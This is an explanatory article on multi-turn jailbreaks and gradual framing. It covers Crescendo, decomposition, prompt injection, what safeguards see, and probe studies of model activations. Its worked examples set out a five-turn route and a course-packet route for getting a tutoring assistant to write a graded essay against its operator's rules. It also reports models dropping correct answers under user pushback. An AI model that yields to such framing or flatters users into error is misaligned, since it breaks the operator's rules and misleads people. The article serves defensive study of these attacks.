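# How jailbreaks build a frame gradually, over several turns or documents

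## Conversations, safeguards and what each safeguard can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to produce something it should refuse because of its safety training or the rules of the company operating it. The input can be one message, or it can be a long conversation or a bundle of documents in which each piece looks ordinary and the last request seems only to continue what came before. Attacks have moved towards this gradual kind. *SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting them, describes recent attacks as sequences of innocuous turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) in which no single message contains the malicious intent.

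Companies differ in how broadly they define "jailbreak". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, uses the word only for adversarial prompts that get round refusal training and extract harmful help. Microsoft, in an April 2024 announcement, also counted harmless rule-breaking, such as getting an assistant to talk like a pirate. The broader definition is useful because it allows an example with nothing at stake, such as a bookshop whose chat assistant must never give away how a novel ends.

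### The whole conversation is the input

The model behind that assistant stores nothing from one reply to the next. Software around it combines the operator's instructions, any documents, all the earlier messages and replies, and the newest message into one text, the context, and the model generates its reply from all of it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developer documentation for the Claude models, says the service is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with every request. In its examples, a greeting alone uses 12 input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), while a request containing the greeting, a reply and a new question uses 30. A beta feature, message threads, lets Anthropic's servers hold the history so that the developer need not resend it, but the model's reply still depends on that history.

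Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, put the process into symbols. For a single conversation their notation reduces to two lines:

rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

V is the model, qₜ is the user's message at turn t, and rₜ is the reply, which the model samples from a probability distribution that depends on qₜ and the history H. The history starts with the operator's instructions, if any, and each turn adds a message and a reply. The model's earlier replies therefore affect its next one, and the same message after two different histories is a different input. The history is only text, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the developer, rather than Claude, can write the earlier "assistant" messages in a request.

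Besides facts, context supplies assumptions about what the exchange is for, who is taking part, what kind of text is under way and what is acceptable in it. These assumptions make up the frame, which governs how the model reads a request. At the bookshop, "what happens in the last chapter?" is a plain request for a spoiler if it opens the conversation, but it reads differently after twenty messages of work on a study guide that now covers every chapter but one.

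Gradual framing means building a frame in small pieces so that a later request appears to follow from it. The pieces can be turns or exhibits, which are the parts of a supplied document, such as the syllabus and the sample answer in a course packet. Li and colleagues argue that escalating dialogues work mainly because earlier turns change how the model interprets later ones, not because of the number of questions, and they test this claim by experiment. Gradual framing is hard to detect largely because many honest customers also write study guides.

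### Four layers of protection

Developers combine the model's own refusals with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic's 2026 post on the safeguards around its Claude Fable 5 model lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The safeguards that matter for gradual framing are refusal training, input filters, output filters and account monitoring, and each works from different material.

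Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The model has access to the whole context, while many filters see only part of it. But that context includes the frame, so the frame can act directly on the model.

An input filter is a separate classifier that scores what the user sends, and an output filter scores what the model writes back. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes both in its Azure service, which runs the prompt and the completion through a set of classification models. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a service that evaluates the input first. If the input fails, the service returns a preset message and discards whatever the model produced. If the input passes, the service evaluates the response, which it can replace with a preset message or return with sensitive details masked.

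Designers also choose how much text these filters receive. Early guard models such as Llama Guard and WildGuard classified queries and responses independently, without the surrounding conversation, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks. Newer ones add the dialogue history. A message-level filter scores one message or reply without the rest of the conversation. A conversation-level monitor judges the message or reply together with what came before it, and an exchange classifier judges the model's output together with the input that led to it. Cost favours sending less text. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets developers send only the latest user message to the guardrail, on the grounds that this can improve performance and save money in long conversations.

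OpenAI combines several of these safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. In every conversation, a fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a second model, which reasons about where the reply falls in a list of threats and blocks high-risk replies. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that work from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. Small classifiers of this sort are called probes. If the activations suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply, and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume.

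Account monitoring covers a longer stretch of behaviour and often takes effect after the fact. OpenAI may send accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review, and in some cases to human reviewers, who can consider repeated attempts or a pattern of escalation. The company can then apply stricter blocking to the account, restrict its access to certain capabilities or ban it. A business that serves many people through one OpenAI account can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

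### Observation scope

Li and colleagues sort safeguards by how much of the interaction they cover, which they call observation scope, and distinguish three levels.

| Observation scope | What the safeguard receives | What it could catch at the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The current message, the current reply, or both | A blunt request for the ending |
| Session | The full history of one conversation | A study guide that creeps towards the ending |
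| Cross-session | Several conversations, linked together | A customer who asks about a different scene in each of ten chats and pieces the ending together |

The customer with ten chats is using decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts and combining the answers later. Decomposition can work without any frame because no single reply has to break the rule. OpenAI includes decomposition in its threat model for cyberattacks, noting that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

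How much of a conversation a safeguard can see matters even when nobody is attempting a jailbreak. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user may intend, but the whole conversation can. It also runs these tests with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

Technical limits can prevent a company from widening a safeguard's scope. OpenAI runs another monitor on Astra, which looks for an AI agent acting outside its user's instructions. Some requests reach that monitor through an interface that attaches no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks each request, but it cannot join them into a complete sequence or automatically pause the conversation. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI has expanded the context its misuse monitors cover.

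### Two rates

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having produced the forbidden content. The judge is often another language model. Li and colleagues distinguish the judge, which is only part of the experiment, from the monitor, the safeguard that a deployed system can apply. In their formulation, an attack succeeds if the judge's score reaches a set threshold at any turn within a fixed limit.

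An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the counting method. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) report that their gradual attack on GPT-4 had an average success rate of 56.2 per cent over 50 tasks. On a binary count of the tasks it managed to break, the rate was 98 per cent, or 49 out of 50. OpenAI counts from the defender's side in its multi-turn tests, where a model given n attempts passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. Each method is valid, but the resulting figures should not be compared directly.

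A safeguard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate should be read alongside the false positive rate, the share of innocent messages or conversations that a safeguard flags. Anthropic describes the trade-off in terms of a "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. A wider margin lets less harm through but blocks more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biology safeguards for OpenAI and found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, and allowed 95.3 per cent of benign requests, down from 99 per cent. These figures are consistent with the trade-off but don't measure it cleanly, because the two models differ in other ways too.

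For long conversations, it also matters whether the rate is per message or per conversation. If a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent messages, and its errors are independent, it will flag something in about 18 per cent of innocent twenty-message conversations.

### From single prompts to Crescendo

The first jailbreaks of safety-trained models were single prompts, either handwritten or automatically optimised, according to *Conf-Guard* (2026). The best-known handwritten ones were called "Do Anything Now". The optimised ones added a computed string of characters to a forbidden request, and finding that string usually required access to the model's internals. According to *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), both kinds often contained identifiably malicious text, so an input filter could stop a jailbreak once it was known.

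Three Microsoft researchers published a jailbreak called Crescendo in April 2024. A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless question related to the real subject. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers back to what the model has just written, so that it is mostly the model's own replies that lead it to content it would have refused at the outset. Microsoft reported that this usually took fewer than ten turns. Its standard prompt filters had missed the attack because no individual prompt was a threat, so it adapted them to read the preceding conversation as well.

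Earlier jailbreaks had also used several turns, and Russinovich and colleagues measured Crescendo against one of them, the Contextual Interaction Attack. They distinguished Crescendo by its lack of openly hostile text and its reliance on the model's output. They also compared it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish that anything similar happens inside a model. It is more telling that the attack is not effective on systems that keep no conversational history, a limitation Russinovich and Salem acknowledge. Crescendo depends on that history, which also lets an ordinary user type "make it shorter" and get a sensible answer.

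Other methods followed quickly. Li and colleagues, who closed their search on 10 August 2026, counted 45 distinct multi-turn jailbreak methods. They included only methods that use at least two real exchanges with the model or several coordinated conversations, and left out single prompts that contain an invented dialogue. *SpecGuard*, by contrast, classes many-shot jailbreaking, which packs many made-up examples into the context, as a multi-turn attack. Li and colleagues' count would exclude a course packet sent in one message and answered in one reply, even if its exhibits build a frame much as a conversation does.

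OpenAI reports that Astra resists attackers that adapt over several turns better than its earlier models did, including attackers unlike those it trained on. OpenAI's red-teamers, who attack its systems to find weaknesses, still found more jailbreaks before release, which the company then had to address. The question Crescendo raised in 2024 therefore remains open: how can a model refuse a request that arrives alone, yet grant it after a series of ordinary messages?

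## How a frame is assembled over turns or exhibits

Earlier messages can change a model's answer to the last one because they supply context missing from the last one. Suppose a university's tutoring assistant has instructions that let it explain the material and comment on drafts, but not write answers that students will hand in for marks. A history student has an essay due on why Britain's canals lost their traffic to the railways. If the student opens a chat by asking for the finished essay, the assistant declines and offers to help with an outline.

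Suppose the student uploads a course packet instead. Exhibit A, the syllabus, lists four numbered essay questions. The first three are from earlier years, and the fourth, on the canals, has this term's submission date beside it. Exhibit B is a marking guide that describes a first-class answer. Exhibit C holds sample essays on the first three questions, each with a grade and an examiner's comments. Exhibit D is a blank page headed "Sample essay 4". The student asks the assistant to complete the packet. Doing so means writing the canal essay, although the student's message mentions no essay or deadline.

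### What the pieces supply

The syllabus and the marking guide suggest that somebody is preparing teaching material. This matters because the tutoring rule depends on how an essay will be used. The same essay may be acceptable if the class will study it, but it isn't if a student will hand it in. The assistant can't observe the use, so it has to infer it from the context, and the packet makes the permitted use look more likely.

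Claims about purpose sway tutoring models. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave AI tutors the solutions to maths problems and told them not to reveal the answers. Simulated students then tried to extract the answers in six ways. The most successful was made-up context, in which the student invented a reason why revealing the answer was logically or educationally necessary. Averaged across the models, tutors revealed the answer in 74 per cent of these conversations, compared with 47 per cent under emotional pressure. When they did reveal it, it took about five turns with made-up context and nearly ten with emotional pressure.

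Most of these tutors were small open models. GPT-5, tested separately, withheld answers far more reliably, though its hints sometimes gave too much away. The students' messages also came from a fixed set, so they did not build on one another. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the stated reason, which is one part of a frame, than about how a frame is built gradually.

The packet also implies roles that nobody has claimed. Whoever assembles syllabuses and marking guides is presumably a lecturer or a teaching assistant, and the AI becomes a colleague filling a gap. A lecturer may reasonably ask for things that a student may not. Stating credentials outright can have surprisingly little effect. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a partner's expertise and experience produced a 6 per cent asymmetry, too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the model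 that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgement significant weight had more effect. If that result carries over, a role has most effect when it comes with a duty, and a half-finished packet implies a duty to finish it.

Each genre has its own standard for a finished piece. A tutor's hint is deliberately incomplete, while a sample essay in a course packet is complete, polished and long enough to earn the grade printed at the top. An outline would be a good answer in a tutoring chat, but it looks unfinished under the heading "Sample essay 4", so the assistant's rule to give only hints now conflicts with doing the task well.

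Shared facts are those the student can assume in the next message without arguing for them, such as the wording of the questions, the expected length and the existence of three samples. One fact, the submission date beside question four, counts against the request. The model can recognise the problem only if it connects that date in Exhibit A with a blank page in Exhibit D.

Because the exhibits are numbered, "Complete Exhibit D" or "now the fourth one" identifies the canal essay exactly without naming any of its content. People talk to assistants like this all the time. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 36.4 per cent of user messages after the first in real chats were self-contained. A safeguard that treated every backward reference as suspicious would flag most of an ordinary conversation.

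### The same frame over five turns

The student can build this frame in conversation, starting from nothing but the list of questions.

| Turn | What the student asks for | What changes in the frame | Why it looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A study plan covering the four questions | The purpose is now revision, and each question has a number | Planning is part of a tutor's job |
| 2 | A checklist of what markers look for | Student and assistant share a description of a first-class essay | Students may know the criteria |
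| 3 | A sample paragraph on question 1, from an earlier year | The assistant now writes samples as well as explaining | Teachers use worked examples, and nobody will submit this one |
| 4 | Full sample essays on questions 1 to 3, in one format | Complete, polished essays become the normal output, in a numbered series | It extends turn 3 and still concerns old questions |
| 5 | The fourth one, in the same format | The series reaches the question that is due this term | It finishes a set |

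An honest student revising for the course could send the first four messages. Only the fifth, which is also the shortest, asks for something against the rule. Turn 3 arguably changes the most, because it adds writing to the assistant's job, and turn 4 only asks for more of it. In their review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues write that later requests can "inherit the apparent legitimacy of earlier turns". Here, the request for the canal essay seems legitimate because it follows three essays that nobody would hand in.

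The assistant's own replies do part of the construction. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), a paper about accuracy and not about jailbreaks, treats every reply as carrying an interpretation of the task, which stays in the context after the user has said something that contradicts it. If U stands for all the user's messages so far and A for the assistant's earlier replies, the paper's claim is that, on average,

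p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

The model is less likely to answer correctly when its context includes its own earlier replies than when it includes only the user's messages. Huang and colleagues give an example from programming. A user had code for one method of displaying clusters and asked for a different one. The model carried a distance measure over from the old code into the new, where it caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed, the model wrote correct code.

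On average, a model's earlier replies have a modest effect on its final answer, and the effect depends on the reply. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took nearly 3,000 conversations in which users had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite its final answer. Scores rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then picked 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the full task was given in one request, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. Some of that improvement could come from running the model again, though a check on one of the five models found a gain beyond that. If refusals behave like accuracy, which the experiment didn't test, a single reply such as the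 one at turn 3 could matter more than the length of the chat.

Omitting replies also has a drawback. In the real chats that Huang and colleagues studied, hiding all the assistant's replies made later answers somewhat worse, because users refer back to those replies. For example, a tutor that could not see the checklist it wrote at turn 2 would be of little use at turn 3.

### A conversation and a packet compared

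In the conversation, the assistant has five chances to object. At turn 4 it could ask whether the student has to submit any of these essays, and the answer would then be part of the context at turn 5. The packet arrives all at once, so the assistant has only one chance to refuse. Packets do have one advantage for the defender. The submission date and the blank essay arrive in the same message, so a filter that reads only that message still receives the entire frame.

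An early objection helps only if the model sticks to it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stick to correct answers, using multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly on their own. They inserted the sentence "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, either before the question or as the user's reply after the model had answered. Models trained further to act as assistants adopted the wrong answer in 12 to 52 per cent of cases when the sentence came before the question, and in 61 to 100 per cent when it came as a reply. A bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" also made these models drop correct answers, while models without the assistant training mostly kept theirs.

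A conversation therefore gives the model more chances to refuse, but it also gives the user more chances to talk it out of refusing. It is unclear how much difference this makes, because Yao and colleagues measured factual answers in two-turn chats with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not refusals in long chats.

In a conversation, the student can also adjust. If the assistant hesitates at turn 3, the student can return to the checklist in the next message and approach the samples from there. Someone writing a packet has to anticipate the objections, but can include three polished essays that the assistant never had to agree to write. The two forms are similar enough that a conversation flattened into a single message can work almost as well as a live one.

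It is also unclear who wrote the packet. Chat software labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, so an uploaded packet is labeled entirely as the user's, even though it contains text apparently by a lecturer, an examiner and three former students. The student may have received it from the department, edited it, or written all of it, and the words could be identical in each case. The model also tends to judge who is speaking more by style than by label, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found by examining a model's internal activations on a chat about gardening.

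### How models weigh format and authority

Research on how models treat sources helps explain why the packet might persuade a model. None of the experiments involves a jailbreak or a course packet, so they provide evidence only about individual elements of the packet.

Institutional sources generally carry more weight with language models than individuals do. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, and attributed each version to an invented source. Overall, government bodies ranked first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

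Repetition overturned that ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's version twice, every model preferred it to the government's, even though both copies came from the same user. Copies from two different users had a similar effect. But when the researchers put both users' names above a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version. The repeated text changed their preference, and the number of people behind it hardly mattered. A packet can use repetition in the same way. If the syllabus, the marking guide and the headings of the samples all describe the essays as teaching material, a single author has made one claim three times, and each repetition may give it more weight.

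Yao and colleagues measured how far a claim shifts a model even when the answer stays the same. Their measure compares the probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A model can switch to a suggested answer only if the suggestion's effect is at least as large as the model's initial preference for its own answer. A claim credited to a professor had a larger effect than the same claim credited to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The order of influence among sources was much the same in base models as in finished assistants, so it seems to come from the pretraining text. Mentioning an option without anyone endorsing it had between half and all of the professor's effect, so some of what looks like deference to authority is a response to seeing the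 words at all.

The arithmetic suggests why a slight frame could change the response to a borderline request but not overturn a firm refusal. Multiple-choice tests can't show whether refusals follow this arithmetic.

Authority also has to suit the content. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people and models rated the credibility of the same statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People gave the scientist higher ratings even when the statements were in New Age prose. Models mostly rated that prose higher when it came from the spiritual leader. When the researchers reworded it in the vocabulary of physics, models rated it higher coming from the scientist, although the new version was just as empty. The study used only two statements of each kind, so it doesn't establish how widely this reversal occurs.

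Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found something similar with methods and statistics. They had models estimate a figure, such as a customer retention rate, from a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed. One source gave a plausible account of its method and, in some versions, impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for the size of the survey. The impossible statistics raised that source's influence about 74 per cent as much as valid ones did. Technical jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the source had to sound competent in its own field, but the models credited its numbers without checking them.

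When Pradhan and Goley showed models the same claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six nearly always spotted the impossible margin of error. They were much worse at catching a subtler error in the marketing example. But the models seldom caught even the errors they could spot in isolation when the claim appeared among other sources. An assistant might likewise notice the date in Exhibit A if asked to check the syllabus, but miss it when asked to finish the packet.

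Some signs of authority work better than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven image-reading models on pictures of news pages. The outlet's brand and web domain affected credibility more than the article's content did, while author, authority and format cues mostly had no significant effect. The packet's effect may therefore depend much more on what its exhibits establish about the task than on a letterhead or tidy layout.

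Instructions, as well as facts, can carry authority. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 or earlier two incompatible formatting rules, one from the operator and one from the user. When given either rule alone, the models followed it at least three-quarters of the time. When given both, they followed the operator's rule and not the user's in 9.6 to 45.8 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

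Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, reports that models which often ignore the operator's priority still respond strongly to social cues such as authority and consensus. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes such cues, all inside a single user message: a requirement from a chief executive or an intern, a recommendation from a scientific journal or a personal blog, a view held by most experts or by a few. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of credentials in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*. The reason may be that a chief executive's requirement is already an instruction, whereas a doctorate only describes somebody. On that reading, the marking guide counts as an instruction, since it specifies what an essay must do.

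### Decomposition, repetition and prompt injection

Decomposition, the method of the bookshop customer with ten chats, is one of three other techniques that can look like gradual framing. In the essay example, it would mean collecting a thesis statement, evidence about freight prices and comments on a conclusion from separate chats, whereas gradual framing produces the whole essay in a single reply. Reviewers therefore have to consider the outputs together to detect decomposition, but to detect framing they have to ask why the last output seemed acceptable.

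Tutoring makes decomposition hard to define, because tutors are supposed to lead students to the answer in steps, and no sensible rule would count every conversation that does this as an attack. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, a tutor gave the answer away in only 4 per cent of conversations, but the simulated student stated it in 75 per cent, often after following the hints. The student model's prompt also contained the solution, so the 75 per cent figure doesn't measure learning.

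Repetition means asking again after a refusal, perhaps in capitals or with a plea, without changing what the request means. The student is relying on luck, or on the model becoming more likely to agree with each repeat. Luck can be enough, because models sample their replies. If an assistant wrongly agreed 5 per cent of the time, a student who tried ten times, each in a fresh chat, would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once without building any frame.

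Zhao and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between a student that sent messages from a fixed list and a student model trained to attack tutors, which could react to what the tutor wrote. One tutor's leakage rose from 46 per cent with the fixed list to 70 per cent with the trained student, while another's fell from 40 to 34 per cent. Neither student was building a single consistent frame.

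Prompt injection is an attack in which an assistant gives text from a less trusted source the authority of a more trusted one. In a typical case, somebody hides a command in a web page or a file, and the assistant obeys it without the user's knowledge. The course packet would contain a prompt injection if its marking guide included a line in white type ordering AI tutors to ignore their restrictions. Deleting that line would stop the attack and leave an ordinary marking guide. The framed packet has no such line. Every exhibit is the kind of material it appears to be, and the effect comes from how the exhibits are arranged.

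Researchers disagree about how to separate jailbreaks from prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as prompt injection, including user messages that imitate the operator's instructions. Their test is whether text is presented as having a role it doesn't have. By that standard, a student who forges a note from the head of department comes close to injection, while one who uploads genuine past essays does not.

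### Mixed cases

Removing material helps classify the harder cases. If the final request would succeed just as often without the earlier exchanges, those exchanges did not frame it. If the final reply would be harmless without the other replies, the attack relies on decomposition. If removing one embedded command makes the effect disappear, the attack was an injection. Some cases meet more than one test.

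Suppose the student follows the five-turn route but asks for the canal essay one paragraph at a time, each as a "sample". This is both framing and decomposition, because the earlier turns make sample paragraphs seem normal and the student still has to join the results. In Li and colleagues' scheme, a method can have several labels. They classify splitting a task within one dialogue as a form of dialogue escalation, and splitting it across isolated sessions as a separate category.

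A refused student may also come back with a reason. Adding "Please, it's due tomorrow" doesn't change the request, so the student is still only repeating it. If the student returns with the marking guide and three old essays, and then asks for the fourth, the attempt becomes framing. The new material gives the assistant grounds to read the request differently, even if the wording is the same.

Retrieval makes it even harder to tell who is building the frame. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, note that retrieved passages and tool output can be part of a gradual jailbreak. Suppose the assistant searches a shared course drive and finds the packet itself. If the student planted the packet, this is gradual framing by an indirect route. If a stranger planted it with a hidden command, it is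 prompt injection, and the student may be the victim. If a lecturer left it there half finished, nobody has attacked anything, but the assistant could still write an essay that a student then hands in.

The lecturer might equally be the one who uploads the packet, wanting the fourth sample for a class after the deadline. The text would be the same as the student's, including the blank page, so the assistant could not tell from the packet alone which of them had sent it.

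## What accumulated context does inside the model

A language model represents each token of its context as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the same word has different activations when different text precedes it. Researchers can therefore look for a frame's effect in the activations as well as in the model's output.

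A researcher could feed the canal essay that the tutoring assistant wrote at turn 5 back through the model, first after the final request alone, then with turn 4 restored, then turn 3 as well, and so on. The wording stays the same, so any change in the model's activations on the essay must come from the preceding conversation.

### The Microsoft experiment

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on Crescendo conversations in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. The Microsoft team included two of Crescendo's three inventors. They used the ordinary chat version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and a version with an extra defence called circuit breakers. Both had 8 billion parameters.

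Circuit breakers act on activations. Their developers, Zou and colleagues, retrained the model on examples of harmful replies, using a penalty that pushed its activations for those replies away from the original model's:

penalty = max(0, cos(original activations, retrained activations))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, and the penalty falls to zero once the arrows are at right angles. A second part of the training kept the activations for harmless replies close to their original values. The retrained model can still refuse normally, but if it starts writing harmful text, its output may become nonsense.

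Zou and colleagues reported that this defence cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8 per cent on average. Crescendo succeeded far more often against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft had an attacker model pursue ten forbidden goals, 20 times each, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to withdraw a message and try another. A judge model scored 54.2 per cent of the attempts on the defended model as successful, only ten points below the 64.2 per cent on the ordinary model. For individual goals, the rate on the defended model ranged from 7.1 to 94.4 per cent. The 3.8 and 54.2 per cent figures come from different papers with different goals and judges, so the exact gap between them means little.

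The judge did not always share the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied those in detail. For each one they built a series of inputs:

xₖ = pₙ₋ₖ₊₁ ∘ rₙ₋ₖ₊₁ ∘ … ∘ pₙ ∘ rₙ

The p's are the user's messages, the r's are the replies, n is the number of turns in the conversation, and ∘ joins pieces of text. The number k is how many of the most recent turns are in the model's input, from only the last request and reply (k = 1) to the whole conversation (k = n). For every k, the researchers recorded activations only for the tokens of the final reply, rₙ.

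To interpret those activations, they trained probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges from the data used for the circuit breakers. They labelled every token of a reply "harmful" or "benign" according to the set it came from, whatever the word was. Each probe took the 4,096 numbers for one token and predicted its label. The probes classified 99.7 per cent of held-out single-turn tokens correctly for the ordinary model and 99.9 per cent for the defended one.

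In both models, as the researchers restored more of the conversation, the probes generally labelled a smaller share of the final reply harmful. With the whole history restored, the reply's activations lay closer to the harmless data than to the harmful data. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt statement of the forbidden goal, the share of the same reply labelled harmful rose sharply.

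In four of the five conversations, the largest drop came between k = 1 and k = 2. Since k counts backwards, k = 2 adds the exchange just before the last one. In the tutoring example, that would be turn 4, with its three finished essays, rather than the gentle opening with the study plan. The early turns may still be necessary, because the model might not answer turn 4 without them. Part of the drop may also occur because a request like "The fourth one, in the same format" hardly makes sense without the preceding turn.

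Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation of how Crescendo works. No single message supplies an openly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a "benign" region at every turn and the model complies. By the last turn, the model has all the material it needs for the forbidden reply, and it still represents that reply as benign.

The experiment supports the second half of that account better than the first. The probes read a reply the model had already written, but whether the model complies is settled at or before the reply's first few words. To show that the benign-looking activations caused the compliance, researchers would have to alter them while the model runs and see whether it begins to refuse.

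### What the probes may be detecting

Five conversations are enough to show that an effect exists, but not how common it is. All five were successful attacks that used one method, Crescendo, on one small model and a hardened version of it. The analysis included no failed attempts for comparison. If the probes score failed Crescendo attempts as equally benign, then appearing benign can't explain why some attempts succeed and others fail.

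The probes may be less reliable than their near-perfect accuracy suggests. The researchers describe splitting the data randomly by token rather than by reply, so neighbouring words from one reply could appear in both the training and the test data. More importantly, all of that data was single-turn, so the probes were never trained or tested on tokens that came after several exchanges. Some of the fall in harmful labels could therefore be the probes failing on unfamiliar input. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether their probes track the model's own representation of harm or some other difference between the training data and Crescendo. One useful control would be to put a long, irrelevant chat about gardening before a plainly harmful exchange. If the share of harmful labels fell just as far, the length of the history would explain the result, rather than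 its content.

Other research on probes supports this worry. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and found that those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Their new designs handled long inputs better, but they write that their work does not fully address jailbreaks and multi-turn data. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a paper on stopping AI agents from leaking private information, reports that probes built for single inputs do not transfer directly to conversations, because activations drift over successive turns.

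A probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it labels something harmful. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. The error suspected in the Crescendo study is the opposite, harmful content labelled harmless, but it would have the same cause, a threshold that doesn't suit the new data. If added history lowered every token's score by a similar amount, the share of tokens labelled harmful would fall even if the model could still tell harmful content from harmless content.

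Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, against Crescendo and two other multi-turn methods. For each setting they averaged the activations for harmful goals, did the same for harmless goals on matching topics, and subtracted:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

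The result, v, is a direction in activation space. The score for a new message with activations h is v · h, which is higher the further h lies along that direction. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen harmful case scored above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Separation was weak in the early turns of the attacks and much stronger in the middle and late turns, especially when v came from the final turns of multi-turn conversations. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm.

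The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on single turns recognises the final reply as harmful. Husieva and Alvarez used a detector trained on conversations and took their readings around the end of the user's message, before any reply. A probe trained only on single turns can miss signs of harm that are present in the activations. The second study is limited because later messages in an attack may simply be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez point out, and because a direction learned from attack conversations may partly capture the escalating style of those conversations. Both studies show only correlations.

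If a model registers harm and complies anyway, the failure must lie between recognising harm and refusing. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately on single-turn prompts, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Husieva and Alvarez compared their harm direction with a direction that separated successful from failed attacks, a rough stand-in for refusal, and found the two only weakly aligned. *HARC* (2026), a layer-by-layer study of Llama 3.1 and other models, reports that Llama's harm and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

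For the tutoring assistant, this is the difference between missing this term's date beside question four and noticing the date but writing the essay anyway. A reminder about the date might fix the first problem but not the second.

### Consistency with its own words

A popular explanation of gradual jailbreaks borrows from psychology. After going along with the small requests, the model supposedly goes along with the large one to stay consistent, as people do in foot-in-the-door experiments.

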